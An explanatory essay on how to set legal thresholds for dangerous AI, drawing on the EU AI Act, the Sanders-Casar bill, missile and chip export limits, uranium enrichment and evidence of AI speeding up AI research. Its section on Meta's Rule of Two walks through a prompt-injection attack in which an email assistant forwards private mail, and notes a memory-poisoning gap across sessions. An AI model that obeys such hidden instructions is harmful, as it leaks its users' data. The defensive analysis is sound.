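Suppose an inspector scores three AI systems from 0 to 1 on four features. System A is a capable, independent agent that its owner keeps on an isolated computer. System B is moderate on all four features. System C is a narrow hacking tool that acts only when a person directs it, but that person has connected it to a large network.

| System | Hacking skill | Breadth | Autonomy | Access | Sum |
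|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

A ban on systems whose scores add up to at least 2.5 catches only A. A ban on systems that score at least 0.5 on every feature catches only B, and a ban on systems that score at least 0.95 on any feature catches only C.

To choose between these rules, a lawmaker has to take a position on how the features interact. Adding the scores makes sense if features can replace one another, so that extra autonomy makes up for missing breadth. Requiring all four makes sense if their effects multiply, because a system with almost none of one feature can then do little harm. The third rule suits features that are dangerous by themselves at an extreme level.

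Adding scores also requires weights. If access counts three times as much as each of the other features, A gets 3.0, B gets 3.6 and C gets 4.2, which reverses the order. The lawmaker would also have to express hacking skill and access in comparable units. The other two rules avoid both problems, since each feature needs only its own cut-off.

A rule that prohibits only systems with all four features can be easy to evade. System A is legal under it only because its computer is isolated. The owner could connect that computer to the internet in a few minutes, and System A would then probably cross the line on all four features. Such a rule works only if it treats a feature as present whenever someone could easily add it.

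### The EU's list without weights

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider when it does so. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission must also consider benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The last criteria concern the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

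The annex doesn't give these criteria any weights. Under Recital 111 of the Act, the European Commission should base its decision on an "overall assessment". The Commission's guidance on AI agents adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The same feature might therefore decide one case and matter little in another.

Because the rule is vague, a developer can't design a model to stay just under a fixed threshold, and the Commission can respond to combinations of features that lawmakers did not foresee. But the developer also can't tell in advance whether its model will qualify. That uncertainty is tolerable when designation brings extra duties and the developer can later ask for a reassessment, though it would be much harder to defend if building the model were a crime.

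The Act covers only general-purpose models, so officials first have to decide whether a model is general enough. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a test that joins two features. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP as roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters, the size that the Act treats as a sign of generality, on a large amount of data. By the formula C = 6ND, such a model would read about 17 trillion tokens:

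10²³ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³.

The guidelines make exceptions for narrow models. A model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. These exceptions exclude harmless models, but they would normally exclude a tool that designs proteins too, since it generates neither language nor images. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the kinds of data the Commission should consider, but the Commission would never get to apply that criterion to a tool that handles only such sequences.

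### Aguirre's three properties

*Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes strict rules for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, because he thinks this combination carries the most acute risks. Systems that lack at least one of the three would face milder rules. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous and skilled but narrow.

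Aguirre would start with liability, because it is quicker to set up than a regulator. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm their systems caused, even without proof of fault. In some cases, executives would face personal criminal liability. A developer could escape the strictest rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it had strong enough guarantees of safety and control. Aguirre hopes companies would then choose not to build the dangerous combination.

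A company could evade this rule by hiding or removing a single property. If inspectors recognise each of the three properties 90% of the time when it is present, and their mistakes are independent, they will recognise all three in about 73% (0.9³) of the systems that have them.

Users can also restore a property that the developer left out. For example, if a model only answers questions, they can add software that carries out its suggestions. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. His liability rule deals with this partly by putting the burden of proof on the developer.

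He also proposes fixed caps on compute as a backstop. No model could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in training, and no system could run at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. By his estimate of H100 performance, the second cap would allow roughly 100,000 of these Nvidia chips to work on one system. Companies would have to report training and running compute once they reached a hundredth of either cap.

Aguirre set the training cap above the compute used for any model that existed when he wrote in 2025, so it would not have banned anything already built. The cap is 1,000 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Because Aguirre also caps how fast a model can run, a company can't make up for less training by running the model at unlimited speed, though it could still let the model work for longer.

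His counting rules also close a loophole: a distilled model's training compute includes the compute that went into the larger model it learned from. But if a developer trains several models and people decide which one to keep, the compute used for the discarded models does not count.

Aguirre wants regulators to be able to adjust the caps as hardware and algorithms improve. No government has enacted his plan, so there is no evidence of how companies would adapt to it.

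### Meta's Rule of Two

A similar rule already guides engineers who build AI agents. It addresses prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits an agent to two of the following three properties within a session:

- It processes inputs that could come from an attacker.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
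- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant could easily have all three properties. An attacker sends a message telling the assistant to forward the owner's private correspondence, and the assistant reads the message, finds the correspondence and sends it. Removing any one of them stops this attack. The assistant might read mail only from trusted senders, lose its access to old messages or wait for the owner's approval before sending anything.

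The limit of two comes from how the attack works. Meta's engineers did not have to measure how autonomous or intelligent the agent was. A developer can check most of the rule by looking at the agent's permissions. The engineers adapted the idea from a rule for the Chromium web browser and from what the programmer Simon Willison called the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out.

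The rule works less well for other attacks. An agent with no access to private data can still do damage with the other two properties, if it reads a malicious instruction and has permission to post messages or delete files. The rule also covers only a single session, which leaves a gap if an agent carries notes from one session into the next. A hidden instruction could enter the notes in the first session and take effect in the second, when the agent has a different pair of properties.

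Meta intends the rule to last until researchers can reliably make models detect and refuse prompt injections. The rule reduces the damage from one known kind of attack by limiting how people use a system. A lawmaker who wanted to ban a kind of AI would need a similarly clear account of how the AI could cause a catastrophe, but no such account exists for many of the feared catastrophes.

### A ban on any one trait

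Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took the opposite approach in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. It has not become law. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that the bill counts a system as superintelligence if it meets either of two conditions: it outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

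An earlier summary from Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold. It covered systems that matched human performance across a broad range of domains, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Including easily modified systems would help with System A, whose owner could quickly add the missing feature.

The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. These traits include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons,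 deceive people, and modify the system's own functions.

Nobody could lawfully develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of these traits. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. According to Reason, the criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The magazine's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already develop. The sponsors said when they announced the bill that today's models could hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. By their own account, existing models have at least two of the traits. Lawyers could argue about whether a particular model "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also covers automating research, without that qualifier.

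Sanders and Casar could reply that they mean to stop today's most advanced work. The bill would immediately pause development of systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. But Stan reports that companies could then apply for a charter to build advanced AI. If the ban on precursor traits still applied, a chartered company could commit a crime punishable by prison just by training a model as capable as those of 2026. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and hopes the technology will produce medical breakthroughs, so a ban this broad would probably go further than he wants.

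The trouble comes mostly from listing features without levels. Read literally, a ban on "deceiving people" with no level attached could include a program that bluffs at poker. A rule based on a single feature needs a high cut-off because the system doesn't have to meet any other condition. In the example of the three systems, one feature was enough for a ban only if its score was at least 0.95.

It also needs accurate tests, since false alarms add up. Suppose inspectors test for six traits, and each test wrongly flags 5% of harmless systems. If the errors are independent, the inspectors will wrongly ban

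1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

of harmless systems. To keep the total at 5%, each test could wrongly flag only about 0.9%.

Some people who want stronger regulation also oppose the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and can see a case for a temporary pause, but thought the proposal went too far when its sponsors announced it. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" covering only AI that improves itself. That would remove the problem of combining traits, but Congress would still have to define self-improvement, a term the current bill uses once without defining.

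### Range and payload

Governments have more experience with combined limits on other technologies. In April 1987, seven of them, including the United States, Britain and Japan, announced the Missile Technology Control Regime. Members agreed to refuse almost all exports of missiles able to carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km.

Both numbers came from a particular threat. A fairly crude nuclear warhead weighs about 500 kg, and 300 km is roughly the shortest distance over which rivals in a small region might want to deliver one. A missile had to meet both conditions because a long-range missile with a tiny payload could not carry such a warhead.

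Range and payload depend on each other, however. A missile with a lighter warhead reaches a higher speed and flies further. If u is the speed of its exhaust, its final speed is roughly

v = u × ln(full mass / empty mass)

and its greatest range over a short distance is about v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Both masses include the warhead, and the empty mass leaves out the fuel. The formulas ignore air resistance and the time the engine takes to burn.

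Suppose a missile has an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres a second, 2,110 kg of fuel and a body of 1,200 kg. It flies about 280 km with an 800 kg warhead, just short of the limit, and about 350 km with a 500 kg warhead. The seller could truthfully advertise a range of 280 km, even though anyone could make the missile exceed the limit by fitting the lighter warhead.

China's M-11 missile caused this dispute. China advertised a range of just under 300 km, but with a payload well above 500 kg. The United States imposed sanctions over transfers to Pakistan. In 1994, China agreed to judge missiles by their "inherent" capability, which is whether they could carry 500 kg for 300 km. Under the regime's own rules, governments are also supposed to consider the trade-off between range and payload.

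Testing an AI model only as sold would be like relying on the advertised range. Inspectors would need to test the most dangerous combination of tools and reasoning time that a user could easily set up.

Manufacturers also adapted by designing missiles that really did fall below the line. Russia offered an export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. India and Russia gave their jointly developed BrahMos missile a range of 290 km and extended it after India joined the regime in 2016. The exporters gave up some performance to comply, but a missile with a range of 280 km is hardly less dangerous than one with a range of 300 km.

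The payload limit also fitted nuclear warheads better than chemical and biological ones, which can be much lighter. In the early 1990s, members therefore added weaker controls on missiles that could fly 300 km with any payload. Large surveillance drones later caused another problem because they can meet both conditions. In 2020 the United States stopped applying the near-ban to drones that flew slower than 800 km an hour, after China, which is not a member, had taken some of the market. The original numbers have lasted almost 40 years, but governments have changed what they apply to.

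### Chips built to fit the rule

American limits on chip exports to China lost their effect much faster. The first, from October 2022, applied to chips that both had a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do in a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

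The A100's processing score was 4% above the first limit, and its connection speed was exactly at the second. Officials included connection speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.

Within weeks, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with a slower connection. It did the same with its next chip, the H100, and sold the result as the H800.

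| Chip | Processing performance | Connection speed (GB/s) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 |

The H800 had more than three times the processing performance named in the rule, but it was legal because the rule restricted only chips that met both conditions. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. Officials had restricted connection speed, but DeepSeek's engineers partly made up for the slower connections with skilled programming.

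In October 2023, the US government dropped connection speed and added performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Density was meant to prevent a different kind of evasion, in which a company divides a chip with a performance score of 4,800 into two with scores of 2,400 and a customer buys both. Each half would also have half the area, so the density would stay the same.

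Under the new rule, a chip needed a licence if its performance was at least 4,800, or if its performance was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A second tier covered chips with a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia then designed the H20. Its performance of 2,368 was just below 2,400, and its density of 2.9 was below 3.2, so it avoided every condition. It did far fewer operations a second than the H100 but could move data in and out of its memory faster, which made it well suited to running finished models. The officials had focused on the features that matter most in training, just as reasoning models were making it more valuable to run a model for longer.

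The government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to let sales resume that summer. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which far exceeds the 2023 limits. Engineers had found ways around the first rule within weeks, whereas the later one was weakened by a political decision.

The chip limits still had some effect, because Chinese customers received worse chips than they would otherwise have bought. An AI developer would have the same incentive to find the best system just inside a combined limit. Before adopting a rule, lawmakers could ask independent engineers to design the most dangerous AI that the draft would allow.

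### Twenty per cent uranium

Inspectors class uranium as highly enriched if it contains 20% or more of the isotope uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction. This line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium has lasted since the 1950s. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and weapons typically use about 90%.

The number comes from the amount of material a bomb needs. About 50 kg of nearly pure uranium-235 can sustain an explosive chain reaction without a surrounding reflector. At 20% enrichment, it takes several hundred kilograms, which makes a practical weapon very hard to build.

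Reactor designers adapted by staying just under the limit. Many research reactors that once used weapons-grade fuel now use uranium enriched to 19.75%, which is an improvement because it is hard to make a bomb from. But in 2024 a group of scientists that included Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, argued that several hundred kilograms of such uranium could be enough for a weapon. They suggested lowering the limit to about 10% to 12%, because companies were planning reactors that would use much more of the material.

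The line is also a poor guide to how soon a country could have a bomb, because most of the work comes early. Engineers measure enrichment work as

work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

Here P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and starting material, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in them. The function V is

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)).

Making 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium takes about 193 units of work if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. The table shows how much of that work is done by each earlier stage, assuming the plant reuses leftover material efficiently.

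| Enrichment reached | Share of the work needed for 90% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 78% |
| 20% | 92% |
| 60% | 98% |

A country that enriches uranium to just below 20% has done more than nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran therefore limited several features together. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. For the first ten years, it could use only about 5,000 centrifuges for enrichment.

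The negotiators chose the combination of limits so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb. More centrifuges, a larger stockpile or a more enriched one would shorten that time, and the negotiators could calculate by how much. They could therefore have allowed more of one feature in exchange for less of another without changing the time needed. The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

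The agreement collapsed for political reasons, but its method is the best model for a combined AI limit. The negotiators agreed on what outcome to prevent and how much warning they needed, then derived the numerical limits from a tested account of how the features combine. An AI regulator could set a similar goal, such as a year's warning before a system could escape human control. Nobody yet has the equations to turn that goal into limits on compute, autonomy and access.

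## Should a line be fixed or allowed to move?

Negotiators with Iran could work out how much uranium was too much because physics sets a threshold above which a chain reaction grows by itself instead of dying out. If AI had a threshold like that, lawmakers could look for it instead of choosing one.

### How critical mass works

When a nucleus of uranium-235 splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some escape from the material and some are absorbed by nuclei that don't split, but others split more nuclei. If each fission causes an average of k new fissions, 1,000 fissions become 1,000 × kⁿ after n rounds.

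| k | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 366 | fewer than 1 |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | about 2,700 | about 21 million |

Whether uranium can sustain a chain reaction depends on its mass, shape, density and surroundings together. A 50 kg ball of nearly pure uranium-235 can sustain one, but the same 50 kg hammered into a thin sheet can't, because too many neutrons escape. A thick reflector around the ball cuts the mass needed to about 15 kg, and doubling the metal's density cuts it to a quarter. A limit on mass alone would therefore be wrong for most shapes and densities. But these factors together determine k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, and the threshold is exactly k = 1.

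Engineers still choose their own limit below that threshold. American rules for storing spent reactor fuel generally require k to stay at or below 0.95. Engineers can keep this margin because k can be estimated before it reaches the threshold. Below the threshold, one starting fission leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) fissions, which is two when k is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago tracked this rise as they built the first reactor layer by layer, and predicted which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction.

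### Research that speeds itself up

The closest thing to critical mass in AI is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems do the next round of research better. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives the condition for this loop to accelerate without new hardware.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. But the next doubling is also harder, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Progress speeds up only if each doubling of total research input more than doubles software efficiency. If r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total input doubles once, the condition is r > 1, and each doubling of efficiency takes

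2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 15.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 17 months |

Like k, r depends on several things, including how good the AI researchers are, how much computing power they have for experiments and how many ideas are left to find. But r describes a whole research programme and can fall as the ideas run out, so an inspector can't determine it by examining a model. It would therefore be of little use for a ban on building a certain kind of system, although it might be useful for a limit on how companies do research.

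### The evidence from Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, the non-profit that analysed OpenAI's loss figures, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

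METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

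The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The result also depends on models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit an unchanged pace with one sudden jump, but the internal ones could not. A regulator who saw only released models might have missed the acceleration.

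*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year. METR writes that readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, and that even people who saw the redacted evidence could interpret much of it in more than one way.

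Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. The company drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July records. Claude investigated how much of each kind of task AI was doing, and a separate Claude model graded the answer on a scale devised by Epoch AI. AI "leads" a task if it does most of it from general instructions while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

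The rise since February is probably real, but the exact share is hard to trust because Claude graded Claude. The share also can't substitute for r, because progress would slow in a field that had run out of good ideas even if AI led every task.

### Has research passed the threshold?

A doubled pace doesn't settle this. Suppose each step of progress people make leads to another half step through better AI tools, which leads to another quarter step, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.5), or two steps. The pace would double and stay there, like a pile of uranium with a k of 0.5.

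Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the doubling points to something much larger. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted material. The argument has three steps:

1. Capability grows through both training compute and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally, and compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

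2. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, output grows with the square root of labour. To find methods two to three times as fast with the same computing power, a company needs four to nine times as much labour.

3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so even a steady doubled pace needs more and more help from AI. After several months, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up of researchers at perhaps tenfold.

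Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up from AI of about twelvefold. Cotra writes that if AI's help keeps growing at this rate, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

This argument depends heavily on the square root. If experiments matter less than Cotra assumes, a much smaller speed-up in researchers' work would explain the same doubling. The staff reports are weak support too, because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) made that criticism of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report. It also faulted Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

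The evidence shows strong feedback, but nobody knows whether r is above 1. The cleanest test would be to hold chips and staff constant and see whether progress still sped up, though companies in a race have little reason to run it.

Anthropic's policy uses a different number. According to Cotra, the company will consider its threshold met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

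People chose a factor of two as the line, but the effects on research increase gradually, and any that occur at two already occur at 1.97.

### Why draw a line on a slope?

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, gave one reason to fix a line in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). People who can't bargain over every detail tend to settle on a point that stands out to all of them, which Schelling called a focal point. Two people who must meet in New York but can't arrange a place may both go to Grand Central Station. In war, "no gas" is a focal point but "some gas" is not, because each side would have to guess how much the other meant, where, and against whom.

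A focal point can therefore be useful even if danger doesn't rise sharply there. Compute limits at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP benefit somewhat from this, since round powers of ten are easy to remember and hard to weaken gradually. But they stand out only as written numbers, and there are several of them, so a government that dislikes one can propose the next.

There are two conspicuous places to draw a line on AI research done by AI. One is to use no AI at all, but companies passed that point years ago. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei as noting that AI models have long written code for filtering data and made chips run mathematical operations more efficiently. The other is where a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without any human involvement or understanding, but a limit there might come too late. Amodei wants a line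 somewhere between the two, where no point is conspicuous.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) when lawmakers should fix a line in advance. A rule, such as a speed limit of 90 km/h, settles what is allowed before anyone acts. Under a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, a court decides afterwards. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work each time someone applies it, so rules suit acts that many people repeat in much the same way.

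Suppose developing a good numerical rule for training runs costs $10 million in research, and checking a run then costs $50,000 under the rule and $500,000 under a standard. The rule saves $450,000 per run, so it takes 23 runs to recover the research cost. If better methods make the number obsolete after a year, at least 23 runs must happen in that year for the rule to save money overall. Few companies train the most advanced models, so on cost alone a standard could easily be the better choice.

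When the harm may be irreversible, timing matters more than cost. A court ruling that a model had been unreasonably dangerous would be of little use after a catastrophe, so someone has to decide beforehand. A regulator could do this without a numerical threshold, by applying a standard such as "adequate safeguards" to license each large training run before it begins. Developers would then know less about what to expect, and much would depend on the regulator's independence.

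### Passing lines in small steps

In February 2026, a post on LessWrong argued that red lines for AI were failing in practice. People had expected that when a dangerous ability appeared, everyone would notice and something would change. Instead, according to the post, the ability arrived, the company released the model and people argued about definitions. In the comments, the post's author added that each line people draw and then ignore weakens the next, and that if AI one day helped someone carry out a chemical attack, the public might see it as just another crossed line.

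Anthropic's decision that month about Claude Opus 4.6 fits this description fairly well. The model had mastered most of the automated tests for AI research, so the company relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether, with better tools, Opus 4.6 could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two thought the model could do it already. Anthropic went back to those five, found that they had meant an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic, and reported that none of the 16 believed it. It did not report going back to the other 11.

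Von Wendt, whose 2022 post the critic had used as an example, replied that he had only been asking how people could decide when to stop, not proposing particular lines. He saw past failures as evidence of weak commitment, and wrote that a murder doesn't make criminal law unnecessary. He uses "red line" to mean a rule for what developers may do, such as a limit on compute or a required test, rather than an event that sets off an alarm. He and the critic agreed that lines need enforcement, but disagreed about unenforced ones. Von Wendt considered them useful because ignoring or redrawing a line is itself a signal.

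He is right that a broken promise doesn't show that the promise was a bad idea. But commitment and definition are harder to separate than he suggests. Whether a model could replace a junior researcher is a matter of opinion, and a company that wants to continue will tend to adopt the opinion that lets it. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is much less open to interpretation, even if it has other faults.

A fixed line also helps reviewers notice gradual increases in danger that a series of separate judgments can miss. Suppose reviewers compare each new model only with the last one and accept any increase in danger of up to 5%. After 15 models, the danger could have more than doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), although nobody approved a doubling. Reviewers who compared every model with the same starting point would notice. This advantage disappears if companies can move the starting point, as some have done by rewriting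 their thresholds.

### What experts agreed on in 2024

The largest survey on the subject predates most of these disputes. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Oxford's AI governance initiative, reports the views of 166 experts, out of 379 invited in the autumn of 2024. Most of those invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. Participants responded to 98 statements, each of which received between 112 and 161 answers. The researchers ran a public consultation alongside the survey to gather views the experts might have missed.

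Schuett and colleagues defined a red line as a threshold for abilities that are unacceptable whatever safeguards a developer adds. With a capability threshold, by contrast, a developer could make a model acceptable by improving its safeguards.

| Kind of limit | Agreement | Division or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute threshold | Nobody should use it alone to decide that a risk is unacceptable | Some valued it as easy to measure and verify, others thought it easy to game and quick to lose its effect |
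| Capability threshold | It should serve its own purpose alongside other kinds | Current tests make it hard to set and to check |
| Red line | Companies should disclose a breach and inform key stakeholders, as with any threshold | Beyond disclosure, no agreement on what companies should do after a breach |

Schuett and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed that risk thresholds should not change as AI becomes more capable. The order of the results suggests that this drew the least agreement of the five statements on how thresholds should change. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that thresholds should be verifiable by outsiders, enforceable by governments and still workable in future. Schuett and colleagues also asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, but they don't list this among the qualities that participants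 generally agreed on.

The survey only weakly supports movable limits. Most of the experts worked in or near AI policy. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that respondents understood the terms differently and that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The answers also predate nearly all the evidence about AI speeding up AI research.

### Proposals in late 2026

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to ban superintelligent AI now instead of waiting for another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). A ban can be permanent or end when a condition is met. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for the second kind, to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. In the US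 Congress, the Sanders-Casar bill would turn a ban into law.

A ban on superintelligence is easy to state and makes a good focal point. Enforcing it requires a second line at some weaker system, because inspectors who waited for a superintelligence to appear would be too late to prevent it. That second line would raise all the measurement problems again.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose movable limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports their fear that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but companies would have to show that their safeguards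 were sufficient before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and perplexity would be used to measure progress.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

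That criticism is fair to the current text but too harsh on the principle. A limit that rises only when a developer meets a stated condition can still stop a developer who hasn't met it. The condition and the choice of judge have to stay fixed. Tying the limit to human abilities is more worrying. If those include what people can do with AI tools, each better model raises people's abilities, which raises the limit on the next model. Anthropic avoided a similar loop in its weapons threshold by comparing every model with the AI of 2023.

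In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to slow the pace of improvement so that safety work could keep up. His November sequel proposes a legal waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the period. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

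Unlike most fixed limits, a waiting period has the advantage of getting stricter as progress accelerates. If each generation of models takes 90 days to produce the next, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 16%, but if the cycle shrinks to 14 days, the same wait doubles it. However fast research becomes, a 60-day wait allows at most six successive generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows at most four. Better algorithms can't weaken this limit the way they weaken a cap on compute.

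Its weak point is the word "significantly", because a company that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger the wait. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, generously assumes that the wait would apply to every improvement. Even so, the project's model suggests that a 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 would delay fully automated AI research by only about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain. He welcomes the idea and wants a longer wait.

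Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects the whole approach. He compares AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver has to stop because slowing to 50 isn't enough. After reading about the 14 days, he decided that slowing to 85 km/h would have described Amodei's offer more fairly.

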